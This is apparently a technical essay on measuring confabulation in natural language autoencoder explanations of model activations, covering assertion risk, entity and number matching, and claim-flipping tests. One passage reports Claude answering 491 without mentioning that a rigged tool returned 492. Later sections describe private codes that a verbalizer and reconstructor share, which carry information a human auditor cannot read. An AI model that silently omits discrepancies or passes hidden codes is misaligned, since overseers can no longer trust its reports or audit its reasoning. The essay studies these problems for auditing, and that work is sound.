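The judge must quote the source for every claim it labels supported or contradicted. Assertion risk is the share of assessed claims labeled unsupported or contradicted, and confabulated token coverage is the share of the explanation's tokens that those claims occupy.

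Take an invented explanation of the bakery message: "A customer complains about a bakery located near the main railway station in Leeds which charged £60 for the cake and asks for twenty reviews. The model is planning to refuse." Counting each word as one token, the judge might divide it like this:

| Claim | Tokens | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A customer complains about a bakery | 6 | Supported |
| located near the main railway station in Leeds | 8 | Unsupported |
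| which charged £60 for the cake | 6 | Contradicted |
| and asks for twenty reviews | 5 | Supported |
| The model is planning to refuse | 6 | Not assessed |

Two of the four assessed claims fail, so assertion risk is 50%. They occupy 14 of the 31 tokens, so token coverage is 45%.

Risk depends on how finely the judge splits the explanation into claims, while coverage depends on how wordy the false claims are. If the judge counted the railway station and Leeds as separate claims, risk would rise to 60% and coverage would stay the same. If the explanation said only "in Leeds", risk would still be 50%, but coverage would drop to 32%.

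These are the results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released:

| Target model | Assertion risk (%) | Token coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 74.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | 56.9 |

At least three quarters of the assessed claims had no support in the source text. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on automated judgments, but ordinary judging errors couldn't produce figures this high from mostly accurate explanations. Suppose 80 of 100 claims lack support and the judge is right 90% of the time about both supported and unsupported claims. It would correctly reject 72 claims and wrongly reject two, giving a measured risk of 74%, close to the true 80%.

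The same judge would be much less useful for choosing which claims to believe. It would pass 18 supported claims and eight unsupported ones, so nearly a third of the claims it passed would be unsupported. The share is that high because unsupported claims are so common among the claims being judged. An auditor who filters an NLA explanation this way needs a more accurate judge than a researcher who only wants an average.

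The choice of texts may also have raised the figures. The claims came from explanations of activations at the last token of texts from classification datasets, and some of these texts are very short. The sentence about Jonn Hart's real name is about ten words long, while an explanation could run to 150 tokens. An explanation that much longer than its text has room for many invented details. Rates could be lower for long transcripts, which contain more facts for a claim to match.

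### Reading the correlation with FVE

The confabulation index that Lek and colleagues found to rise with FVE during training, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96, is

I = ½ (R/R₀ + D/D₀)

where R is assertion risk, D is the number of writing defects per explanation, and R₀ and D₀ are their values after the warm start. Writing defects include unfinished sentences, repetition and statements that conflict with each other.

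Most of the increase in the index probably came from writing defects. They rose by 0.71 to 1.00 per explanation, to about 1.4 to 1.6, so they roughly doubled or more. Assertion risk rose by at most 11 points, to about 78–84%, so it must have been high already after the warm start. The correlations are therefore between FVE and a general decline in quality, not false claims alone.

Lek and colleagues reduced assertion risk by training with Flow-NLA, their alternative to the reconstruction score. It fell from 83.7% to 71.9% for Qwen, from 77.8% to 60.8% for Gemma and from 81.3% to 72.8% for Apertus. A reader's accuracy on properties of the source text stayed within about one point of the standard NLAs', which suggests that the verbalizers didn't improve only by saying less or being vaguer. Even for Gemma, which had the lowest risk, about three in five assessed claims were unsupported.

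### Scores that react to the wrong changes

A metric can agree with human labels on average and still respond to something other than truth. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this with edited summaries. They took summaries that contained errors, along with human corrections that changed as little as possible, and asked GPT-4 to paraphrase, simplify or otherwise reword the summaries without changing the facts. A good metric should score the corrected version higher than the original and the reworded version about the same.

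QuestEval's scores correlate moderately with experts' ratings, but they didn't meaningfully improve after errors were corrected. SummaC-Conv and two specialized models, UniEval and AlignScore, were overly sensitive to harmless edits, and some metrics' scores changed more after rewording than after a real correction.

MiniCheck and UniEval had trouble with negation. Their scores often fell when a summary was phrased with a negation, such as saying an author "did not realize" a test was on another day instead of saying the author was mistaken about the day. GPT-4o-mini, which Ramprasad and Wallace prompted to rate consistency, did best. It usually scored the corrected summary higher, and its scores changed little after harmless edits.

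Adding a true sentence also raised most metrics' scores, even though it left the error in place. This can happen in SummaC because it averages over the summary's sentences. A sentence copied from the article into the three-sentence summary above would have a best match close to 1, raising the simpler version's score from 0.67 to about 0.75. Assertion risk has the same weakness. Adding four accurate remarks about the bakery message to the invented explanation would halve its risk from 50% to 25%, even though the explanation would still wrongly place the bakery in Leeds.

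Ramprasad and Wallace also trained a small classifier to predict the human labels from surface features such as word overlap. Every metric did worse on the summaries that this classifier misclassified with high confidence. Claims in activation explanations may often be similarly difficult, because a verbalizer's invented names and quotations tend to suit the topic and style of the text.

### A judge that already knows the answer

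A language model that checks a claim against a document may rely on what it learned in training instead. Ramprasad and Wallace tested GPT-4o-mini for this with claims from Wikipedia. Each true claim had a false counterpart, along with an article altered to agree with the false version. The model had to decide what the article supported, whether or not the article was true.

GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported claim higher than the supported one in 0.2% of cases when the article was true and about 3% when it was false. The average gap between the two scores was also significantly narrower when the article was false.

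The three percent error rate is small, and GPT-4o-mini is now an old and relatively weak model, but the errors would be concentrated in texts that auditors have reason to study, such as fiction, misinformation and prompts about invented facts. Suppose a user writes a story in which Leeds is the capital of England, and an NLA explanation contains the claim that the text describes London as the capital. A judge that relies on its own knowledge might accept the claim. Lek and colleagues require the judge to quote supporting text, which should make this mistake less likely, since the story contains no sentence that supports the claim.

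### When the text is the wrong authority

Even a perfect judge of source support would usually not tell an auditor what they want to know. If Claude summarized the bakery message without access to the activation, the message would support nearly every claim in the summary, so the summary's assertion risk would be close to zero. By this measure, an ordinary summarizer would score better than all the released NLAs.

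A claim can therefore be fully supported by the text and still be wrong about the activation. For example, the judge would probably accept the state claim about the speaker's anger just from reading the complaint. Low assertion risk shows that an explanation agrees with the text, but the verbalizer may have produced it by guessing from the topic.

The Russian case shows that the opposite error is also a real concern. Suppose the target model wrongly concludes that the customer owns a rival bakery and wants to damage a competitor. An explanation that includes this would be right about the model and might reveal why it refuses, but the judge would count the claim as unsupported because the message doesn't mention a rival.

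Mistaken beliefs are unlikely to account for most of the 76–93% assertion risk, though. One explanation gave three different real names for Jonn Hart, and the model can hardly have believed all three. Nobody has measured what share of the unsupported claims describe something the model represented.

Like any score that measures only precision, assertion risk rewards vague claims, such as "The text involves a purchase". VeriScore's recall term wouldn't prevent this, because it counts supported claims regardless of how informative each one is. The informativeness measure that Denamganaï proposed would score these claims low, but it requires an estimate of how many activations each claim is true of.

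Counting omissions is another remedy when the relevant facts are known. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) uses a complete list of the facts a text should convey to score recall as well as precision. A small model still scored almost perfectly by reproducing the templates that stated the key facts, so the paper treats performance on differently written text as the real test. Activations have no such list, and the closest substitute is the question-answering test that Lek and colleagues ran alongside assertion risk.

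Excluding claims that the judge can't check creates the most serious gap. VeriScore can leave out opinions and fiction because its users want to know about facts. But an auditor mainly wants to know what the model is planning, suspecting or hiding, and Lek and colleagues' judge doesn't assess these claims. In the bakery example, changing "planning to refuse" to "planning to write the reviews" would reverse the explanation's most important statement but leave assertion risk at 50%.

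Leaving such claims out is better than letting the judge guess, given how many false claims ChatGPT accepted when it had no source to read, but the exclusions should be reported. Min and colleagues recommend publishing FActScore with the share of prompts that a model declined to answer and the average number of claims per answer. Scores for activation explanations should similarly come with the share of claims that the judge didn't assess. For example, an explanation with four supported claims about a bakery and six unassessed claims about the model's intentions would have an assertion risk of 0%, with a note that the score covers only 40% of its claims.

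## Matching names, numbers and quotations

An entailment check needs a language model to judge every claim, but a simple program can check some details by searching the source text for them. If an explanation of the bakery message mentions Leeds but the message doesn't contain that word, the verbalizer probably invented the detail. The search takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. In Kamoi and colleagues' tests, a trivial rule of this kind located errors better than the question-answering metrics did.

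### Names

Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, measured what share of the names in a summary also occur in the article. They used a standard name-recognition program to list the people, places, organizations, nationalities and events in the summary. If N(h) is the number of names in the summary and N(h ∩ s) is the number that have a match in the source, the score is

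precision-source = N(h ∩ s) / N(h)

One summary claimed that people in Italy and the Netherlands were likely to drink less coffee than people in the UK. The article mentioned Italy and the Netherlands but not the UK, so the score is 2/3.

Articles often shorten names, so Nan and colleagues count a name as matched if any part of it, other than words like "the", appears in the article. "Barack Obama" matches an article that has only "Obama". But the rule also misses some errors. The invented "Nigel Goldsmith" would pass because the article about Zac Goldsmith contains "Goldsmith", and "Faisal Khan" would pass in place of "Usman Khan".

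Nan and colleagues suspected that summarizers learn to invent names from reference summaries that contain names missing from the article. They removed every reference sentence with such a name from the training data, which eliminated about a third of the XSum examples. They then trained one BART summarizer on the original data and another on the filtered data, and tested both on articles whose references had passed the filter.

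| Dataset | Names matched in references (%) | Names matched in BART's summaries, original data (%) | Same, filtered data (%) | ROUGE-1, original data | ROUGE-1, filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | 90.5 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 96.6 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 43.7 | 43.4 |
| XSum | 79.3 | 93.6 | 98.2 | 45.6 | 45.4 |

On XSum, the share of unmatched names fell from 6.4% to 1.8%, while ROUGE-1 fell slightly.

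A summarizer can also raise precision-source by using fewer names. After filtering, BART's summary of the coffee article linked the desire to drink coffee to DNA and didn't mention any country. But dropping names doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement, because BART's XSum summaries still contained 79.6% of the names in the references, compared with 80.3% before. *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) describes a summarizer that copies whole names from the article. It improved consistency of names by 2.28 points on average across four datasets, with almost no loss of important content.

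### Numbers

Nan and colleagues left out dates, times and numbers because people write them in too many ways. The bakery message gives the number of reviews requested as "twenty", so a search for "20" would find nothing.

In *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Zhao, Cohen and Webber (2020) trained a model called HERMAN to predict whether an article supports the quantities in a summary. They treated XSum's reference summaries as correct and made a false version of each by replacing its quantities with others of the same type from the article, such as one date with another. Searching the article for these numbers would not reveal the error, so HERMAN was meant to learn what each number refers to. A summarizer usually produces several candidate summaries, and HERMAN picks the one whose quantities it rates as best supported.

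HERMAN distinguished the original summaries from the false versions with 80% accuracy, but it may have done so without learning to check whether a number was used correctly. About 55% of XSum summaries contain a quantity, and fewer than 16% contain one that also appears in the article. The number in most of the "correct" examples was therefore missing from the article, while the false versions always used a number from it. A rule that rejected every number found in the article would be the opposite of a sensible check, yet by these figures it would catch all the false versions and accept about 71% of the correct ones, for an accuracy of roughly 85%.

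The other results are also weak evidence. For BART, HERMAN's choices raised ROUGE-1 precision from 41.5 to 43.5, but always choosing the shortest candidate raised it to 47.0. Zhao and colleagues also asked three volunteers to compare 37 pairs of summaries that differed in one quantity. All three agreed on 19 pairs. They preferred HERMAN's choice in 12 of these and the original in seven, a split that could easily be due to chance.

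### Right words in the wrong relation

A false statement can contain a name or number that matches the source. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an article reports that a tax on insurance will rise from 6% to 9.5%, and a summary states that it will rise *by* 9.5%. The actual rise is 3.5 percentage points. All three volunteers judged this summary more faithful than one with "by 9%", so people can make the same mistake as a search program.

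Another article describes a volcanic eruption and mentions that an earlier one, in 2014, killed more than a dozen people. The summary reports at least 11 deaths in the new eruption. Even if the summary had copied "more than a dozen" exactly, it would still have attributed the deaths to the wrong eruption.

Matching can't distinguish "Alice lent Bob a book" from "Bob lent Alice a book", a pair from Lek and colleagues, because both contain the same names. Similarly, "The bakery charged £40 for twenty reviews" would pass a search of the customer's message. Nan and colleagues called such errors "much harder to identify" than invented names and left them to future work. A match shows that a name, number or quotation appears in the source, but someone still has to check the rest of the claim.

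### Themes, names and details in NLA explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sorted the claims in NLA explanations by specificity to find out which were least reliable. They ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary documents and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the claims that could be checked against the text, classify each one, and judge whether the text supported it.

| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
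|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | About 64% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a Korean historical figure named Jungjong | About 28% |
| Specific detail | An alleged quotation from the text | About 24% |

The large drop in reliability is between claims about themes and claims that name someone, which are almost as unreliable as claims that supply a quotation. These figures come from a language model judge, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe as generally reliable but sometimes mistaken about categories. A string search would probably give different figures.

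Most of the false claims were at least related to the text. One explanation wrongly placed the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" in a passage about Korean records, but this is a real work, known in English as the Annals of the Joseon Dynasty. An exact search would treat this mistake the same as a reference to an unrelated book. It could also reject a correct answer. The Korean snippet that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use to illustrate the warm start cites the Annals in English, so an explanation that gave the Korean title would name the right work and still fail the search.

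In July 2026, an independent researcher scored an NLA's explanations by exact string matching. The score is the share of names, numbers and similar items in an explanation that occur in the tokens the activation came from. If an explanation mentions "Jake" and "17", and the text contains "Jake" but not "17", the score is 0.5.

The researcher trained an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B with Anthropic's recipe. Its explanations had an average string-match score of 0.124, meaning that about one item in eight occurred in the text. A language model judge rated about 90% of the NLA's specific claims as unsupported, so the two checks roughly agree. By comparison, 93.6% of the names in BART's XSum summaries had a match before filtering, although Nan and colleagues accepted partial matches and left out numbers.

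The result comes from one person's work on one model. The NLA may have been relatively weak, since its FVE was 0.41, well below the 0.6 to 0.8 of Anthropic's Claude NLAs. Exact matching also counts translated titles and reformatted numbers as errors. But these problems are unlikely to explain why seven of every eight items had no match.

### Quotations

NLA explanations often contain quotations that are close to the text but not exact, so searching for the exact words is not enough to check them. In an example from Bazzani and Mossing, a text mentions Cornell gift cards and ends with the organizers of a Korean language event wanting to "raise awareness of" something. The explanation quotes this as "We hope this event raises awareness of" and mentions UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. An exact search rejects both the quotation, which is close in meaning, and the universities, which are wrong.

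Counting how many consecutive tokens an explanation shares with its source is more informative than a yes-or-no match. Explanations from Bazzani and Mossing's standard NLA shared an average of 2.8 consecutive tokens with their source. The average was 11.2 for an NLA they trained that reads activations from 12 consecutive positions.

More accurate quotation isn't necessarily an improvement, because an explanation that copied the end of the transcript would pass every search and tell an auditor nothing new. Copying can also produce a good reconstruction score. When Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of an explanation, its FVE was 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-position NLA. Their other tests suggested that copying wasn't yet a major problem for this NLA. But a high match rate is only a good sign if the explanation also contains something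 the auditor couldn't have copied from the transcript.

### When the numbers are on file

Matching works much better when an explanation describes recorded data. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, built a web application that explains interpretability results to people who aren't specialists. ELIA runs three kinds of analysis on the language model OLMo-2:

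- how strongly each input token influenced the output
- which kinds of task produce activations similar to the prompt's
- how features in different layers influence one another

A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives the charts and a summary of the data and writes an explanation.

Nobody has a full list of what an activation contains, but ELIA has all the numbers behind its charts. A program can therefore check a claim such as "Layer 12 had the highest activation" by comparing the recorded values for all the layers. Because each value is recorded with its layer, this checks both the number and the relation, whereas searching a text for "12" would check neither.

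ELIA has Qwen extract the factual claims from its own explanation. A program then checks the numerical claims, and Qwen judges whether vaguer ones, such as "Early layers handle syntax", are plausible given the data. ELIA marked 628 of 667 claims as verified, with rates between 87% and 100% depending on the type of explanation.

Those percentages are hard to interpret because Qwen writes the explanation, selects the claims and judges the vaguer ones. If it gets something wrong about how language models work, the same error may appear in the explanation and pass the check. Eidt and Feldhus recognize this risk and use programmed checks where they can. They also constrain Qwen's judgments with fixed rules and lists of synonyms, and set it to give the same verdict whenever it judges the same claim. The rules may prevent some errors, but repeatable verdicts can still be wrong.

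One published example is an explanation that gives a score of 0.32 for the link between a full stop and the word "It", and includes the claim that the model "recognized the need to start a new sentence". ELIA marked the claim as verified because each token's highest score was above 0.16. Two tokens can both have high scores without being linked to each other, so this check doesn't establish the link or what the model recognized.

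Another explanation claims that high activations in the late layers suggest "a strong confidence in the model's output". Qwen accepted this because it fits the general principle that late layers combine information to produce the output. Testing the claim would have meant looking at the probability the model assigned to its answer.

Even some of the recorded data come from Qwen. ELIA confirmed that a feature in layer 10 concerns "country-related terms" by comparing the explanation with the feature's label, but Qwen had written the label too. The numerical checks don't have this problem, but they show only that the explanation agrees with the analysis, not that the analysis is right about OLMo-2. Eidt and Feldhus tested the analysis by removing the features and paths it had identified, which changed the probability of the model's output much more than removing random ones.

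### Names that the text doesn't contain

An NLA explanation may mention a name that isn't in the text because the model inferred it or plans to write it. A search of the carrot couplet's first line would reject "rabbit" along with the invented "Wearing my white jacket", even though the steering experiment supported the claim that Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit".

In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis of Claude's features supported this. Before Claude gave its answer, a search of the transcript would have accepted "492" and rejected "491", even though 491 explained the answer Claude was about to give.

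The problem is even clearer with models trained to keep a secret word. The word should never appear in their text, so a string-match score would count every correct mention of it as an invention. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, explanations named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of the token positions examined, and another model's secret word at no more than 2.8%.

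One solution is to search what the model writes next as well as what it has read. Bazzani and Mossing developed a version of this for training NLAs, in which they sample four continuations of the text, each up to 40 tokens long, and a judge checks claims about what comes next against them. If several continuations of the couplet ended in "rabbit", the judge could credit the word. This method wouldn't help with a suspicion that the model never expresses, because no continuation would contain it.

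Another solution is to count how often a word appears in the explanations and compare that with the counts for similar words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for five transcripts in which Claude answered an English prompt in another language. Mentions of the reply's language appeared persistently, well before Claude wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. If the verbalizer had been naming languages at random, the others should have appeared too. The researchers knew which language to count because they had already seen Claude's replies.

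## Changing one claim and watching the score

Besides comparing a text with its source, as in the checks so far, researchers can test the score itself by making one claim false and computing the score again. Suppose an explanation of the bakery message correctly gives the price as £40, and someone changes it to £60 without changing any other word. A score that tracks truth should fall. If it hardly moves, an auditor can't use a high score as evidence that the price was right.

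### Errors made by rule

Summarization researchers first made such edits to get training data. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, wanted a model that could detect factual errors. Labels from crowdworkers turned out to be unreliable, and a large set of careful human labels would have cost too much. They therefore wrote a program that took sentences from CNN/Daily Mail articles and changed them by fixed rules:

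| Rule | Original | Changed version | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap a name | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux | False |
| Swap a number | the $12.6million lien | the $3.45million lien | False |
| Swap a pronoun | his estranged wife | your estranged wife | False |
| Negate | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted | False |
| Paraphrase | any sentence | the sentence translated into another language and back | True |

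The replacement names and numbers came from the same article, so searching the article for them wouldn't reveal the error. Without the paraphrases, a model could have learned to treat any change from the article's wording as a mistake. The program also repeated or deleted random words in both true and false examples, so awkward wording didn't signal a false one. It produced about a million examples, half of them false.

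The resulting model, FactCC, reads a whole article and one summary sentence. On 503 sentences from real summarizers, which the researchers labeled themselves, its balanced accuracy was 74.2%. The same BERT model scored 51.5% after training on a standard entailment dataset and 52.1% after training on a fact-checking dataset. FactCC's lead was much smaller in a second test, where a model had to score a true sentence above a false one. It ranked 30.0% of the pairs incorrectly, compared with 32.4% for the best earlier model.

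Most of FactCC's remaining mistakes involved commonsense errors, which people spot easily but which are hard to generate with rules. A model trained on artificial errors learns to find the kinds of error its designers thought to include.

### Five conditions for a factuality metric

Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020), in *GO FIGURE*, used artificial errors to test existing metrics. They proposed that a valid factuality metric must meet five conditions:

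- Boundedness: every summary scores between an unrelated summary and an accurate reference.
- Sensitivity: the score falls as the number of errors rises.
- Robustness: this holds for different types of error.
- Generality: it also holds for different kinds of text.
- Human correlation: the score agrees with people's judgments of real summaries.

They took 500 reference summaries from each of three datasets and inserted up to one, two or three errors. Some errors concerned entities, meaning names and pronouns. The others negated a verb or replaced a word like "powerful" with its opposite. These are some of the average scores on XSum:

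| Metric | Accurate reference | Up to three entity errors | Up to three other errors | Unrelated summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 10.61 | 10.33 | 10.92 | 5.44 |
| BERTScore | 83.76 | 83.21 | 83.26 | 80.08 |
| FEQA | 27.87 | 15.81 | 26.06 | 1.18 |

ROUGE-1 rose when the program inserted negations and opposites. The scores here compare each summary with the article, and a phrase like "did not" probably adds common words that the article also contains.

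BERTScore fell steadily as the number of entity errors rose, with a correlation of −1.00. But a correlation measures only how regular a decline is, not how large. Three entity errors lowered BERTScore by 15% of the distance between an accurate summary and an unrelated one, while FEQA, the question-answering metric, fell by 45% of that distance. For the other errors, FEQA fell by only 7%, so its sensitivity depended heavily on the kind of error.

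These averages understate the effect of an error because the program often failed to insert one. When it tried to add a single entity error, it changed only 59% of the XSum summaries.

Good results on artificial errors didn't always carry over to real ones. Gabriel and colleagues also counted the errors in 250 XSum summaries written by a language model. A good metric would have a strong negative correlation with the number of errors, but FEQA's correlation was 0.04. BERTScore's was −0.17 on XSum and 0.03 on summaries of chat conversations. The annotators agreed only moderately, which would weaken any correlation. Bad results carried over more reliably, since ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L failed on both the artificial and the real errors from XSum.

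### Deleting a claim from an explanation

For an NLA, the reconstruction score is the one to watch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the claims that Claude Haiku 4.5 had judged against the source text, deleted them one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error grew.

Deleting a true claim lowered the score more, on average, than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text had a larger effect than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy for individual texts, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the reconstructor is only a weak verifier of single claims.

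Deleting a claim shows whether it contributes anything to the reconstruction, but testing whether a false version would contribute just as much requires replacing the claim. For example, an explanation that omits a price might score lower than one that correctly gives it as £40, but one that gives it as £60 might score just as high as the correct one.

### Flipping 1,517 claims

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports such a test on Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. Its score is

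r̃ = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, and the cosine is taken after subtracting the average activation. The floor is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations that don't belong together, so r̃ is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. If z is an explanation and z′ is the same explanation with claim c replaced by a false alternative, the effect of the claim is

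Δr̃(c) = r̃(z) − r̃(z′)

The claim counts as reconstruction-dependent if Δr̃(c) is larger than a threshold τ. The unedited explanations scored 0.84 on average, so with τ = 0.05 a flip has to bring a typical explanation's score below 0.79. A language model picked the specific claims and wrote the replacements.

| Threshold τ | Claims that the reconstruction depended on | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
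| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

Random variation doesn't explain the positive results, because 95% of the changes in a noise test were smaller than 0.017. But the true share of specifics with a noticeable effect is probably higher than 2.1%. In a control where the activation was known to encode a topic, a similar test detected that topic only 28% of the time. If the flips missed specifics at the same rate, the corrected share would be about 7.5%. This correction is rough because a topic is not a specific claim, but even at 7.5%, the great majority of specifics have no noticeable effect.

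These percentages depend heavily on how carefully the edits were made. One language model tried for the audit changed only the intended claim in 68.4% of its edits. Most of the rest also rewrote nearby text, which made about seven times as many claims look reconstruction-dependent, so 2% would have looked like 14%. The model that wrote the final edits got 99.3% of them right, and a filter removed invalid ones.

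The 2% also doesn't measure how often the score catches false claims. About three quarters of the claims in a random sample from this NLA were already false, so most flips probably replaced one false statement with another. If an explanation wrongly places the bakery in Leeds, changing "Leeds" to "York" tests whether the reconstruction depends on the city, but a score that measured truth would not need to fall, because both cities are wrong.

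### True accounts against near copies

Denamganaï asked whether the score can distinguish the right explanation from a wrong one that differs in one claim. The score for an explanation c was cos(AR(c), h), where AR(c) is the vector the reconstructor builds from c. He tested this on 40 chat conversations, using a released NLA for the same model, probably the same NLA.

In the easy test, described earlier, the right explanation beat explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. For the harder test, a language model that had no part in training the NLA wrote "rivals", which are copies of the explanation with one claim changed and the same grammar, length and structure. One rival changed the user's concern from trademark compliance to copyright compliance and kept every other word the same.

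The original explanation scored higher than versions with one altered claim in only 60.2% of comparisons. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points over 35 conversations, and the 95% interval of 47–73% includes the 50% expected from guessing. Versions with two or four altered claims gave similar results. There may still be a faint signal, because six kinds of mechanical one-word replacement, which didn't necessarily make a claim false, all gave results closer to 50%, between 48% and 51%.

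The geometry explains why the score barely reacts. The reconstruction was already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Replacing one token moved it by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error. On a sphere, a move of angle b at right angles to an existing error a gives a new error c with

cos c = cos a · cos b

With a = 22° and b = 1.6°, c is 22.055°, so the error grows by about 0.055°. In the measurements, making one claim false and leaving the other wording unchanged raised the error by 0.06°, while substituting an explanation of another conversation raised it by 23.86°. A light paraphrase that kept every claim raised the error by 1.78°, about 30 times as much as the single false claim did.

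The 60.2% is a poor measure of how well the score recognizes truth, because Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's original explanation is true. He checks that the altered content is absent from the conversation, but not that the original content is present. Given how often this NLA's claims are false, many comparisons may have been between two false statements, and even a perfect judge of truth would do no better than chance on those. The result does show that the score hardly distinguishes an NLA's explanation from a near copy. Measuring its response to truth would require starting only from confirmed claims.

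The number of usable rivals was also small. The language model failed to produce a rival for 119 of the 320 places. A judge confirmed that the meaning had changed in only 48% of one-claim rivals, and some of the others had just replaced "benefits" with "advantages". The main result uses only the confirmed rivals.

### Do names and numbers carry the score?

The flips and rivals suggest that specifics hardly affect reconstruction. The independent researcher behind the string-matching test in the previous section concluded almost the opposite in *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*. The researcher rewrote explanations in two ways and averaged the results over 400 samples. One version replaced all the names, numbers and quotations with others of the same kind. The other kept them and changed the topics and descriptions of style.

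| NLA | FVE lost when all specifics changed | FVE lost when abstract content changed |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher's own, for Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.219 | 0.072 |
| Anthropic's public checkpoints | 0.394 | 0.103 |

The researcher's NLA had an FVE of 0.413 to begin with, so changing the specifics removed more than half of it.

Much of the conflict probably arises because some tests change one claim while another changes all the specifics. Suppose an explanation contains ten specifics, and changing any one lowers the score by 0.01. No single change would pass even the lowest threshold in the flip test, but changing all ten could lower the score by 0.10 or more.

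The geometry suggests that the combined loss could be larger than the sum of the separate ones. Denamganaï estimates that corrupting about 62 tokens moves the reconstruction by 22 degrees. If that movement were also at right angles to the existing error, the formula above would give an error of 30.7 degrees. That increase of 8.7 degrees would be about 160 times the increase from one token, with only 62 times as many tokens corrupted.

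Other results in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* support this. Masking all the content words in an explanation removed 96% of the score, so the words have a large combined effect even if few affect the score individually. Individual words also have more effect when there are fewer of them. An NLA for a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, wrote explanations with only a few claims each. At the threshold of 0.02, the reconstruction depended on 48% of the words these explanations attributed to the text, although only 6% of those attributions were correct.

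The edits themselves may explain some of the remaining difference. In the researcher's main example, "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond, WA" became "Austin", and FVE fell by 0.89. But Bing Maps is a mapping service and Stripe handles payments, so the swap also changed the topic and contradicted the explanation's description of a "technical geospatial context". In the opposite edit, that description became a "financial accounting scenario" while Bing Maps and Redmond stayed, and FVE fell by only 0.003. The reconstructor could presumably still infer the original topic from the names.

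Changing Bing Maps to Google Maps would have been a fairer test of the name. The post doesn't report checking that its edits preserved the gist, or that the two kinds of edit changed similar numbers of words, so the table can't show how much of the loss came from the specifics themselves.

Differences between the NLAs are a less likely explanation. The researcher's own NLA was for another model and reconstructed activations less well, but the effect was larger on Anthropic's checkpoints. The measurements do differ. The flip test counts how many claims pass a threshold, while the post reports an average loss, which can be large even if a few names in each explanation account for most of it.

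### False names that still help

Replacing the specifics made the reconstruction worse, even though the text did not support about 90% of them. A false name can help if it resembles the true one, as with the variations on "Grizzell". If the text is about someone called Mike and the explanation calls him James, the reconstructor still gets a common English man's name. Changing James to Peter would preserve most of that information, so carefully changing a single claim may have little effect even when the name is useful.

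Zhang and Turner suggest a less obvious possibility in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, comparing the false claims of their NLAs to subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a language model told to prefer a certain animal also comes to prefer certain numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers picks up the preference for the animal. Claude may similarly have invented different falsehoods for different kinds of text, in a pattern that the reconstructor could learn. They also offer the simpler explanation discussed earlier, that the few true parts are enough for a good reconstruction. An NLA they trained on only the last paragraph of Claude's descriptions had a high FVE, which supports this simpler explanation.

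A large fall in the score after an edit shows that the reconstructor used the words that were changed, but the original claim could still be false.

### A code between the two halves

In the extreme case, a false word carries information that only the NLA's own reconstructor can use. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* demonstrates such private codes with template stories, each with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending chosen from short lists. A small target model reads the story, and the NLA describes the model's activation after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending.

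In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and she later juggles and finds a bead. The explanation put her "at the market carrying a mirror" and had her paint and then find a shell. It had a reconstruction score of 0.94. Flipping each detail gave these results:

| Detail in the explanation | True? | Fall in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| market | No | 0.10 |
| mirror | No | 0.11 |
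| paint | No | 0.14 |
| shell | No | 0.00 |

The three details that affected the score most were all false, and the only true one barely changed it. "Paint" can't be a distorted version of the activity in the story, because the target model hadn't reached that activity yet. The verbalizer had apparently learned to write "paint" for activations with some other property, and the reconstructor had learned which property the word stood for. This is an example of a possibility Šekrst and Geld describe, that a sentence can identify an activation while describing it falsely.

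As described in the section on reconstruction scores, the codes lost most of their effect with an independent reconstructor, while true claims kept theirs. If that reconstructor had simply been worse at reconstruction, the true claims should have lost their effect too. A second independent reconstructor, trained on sentences with different phrasing and word order, gave nearly the same results.

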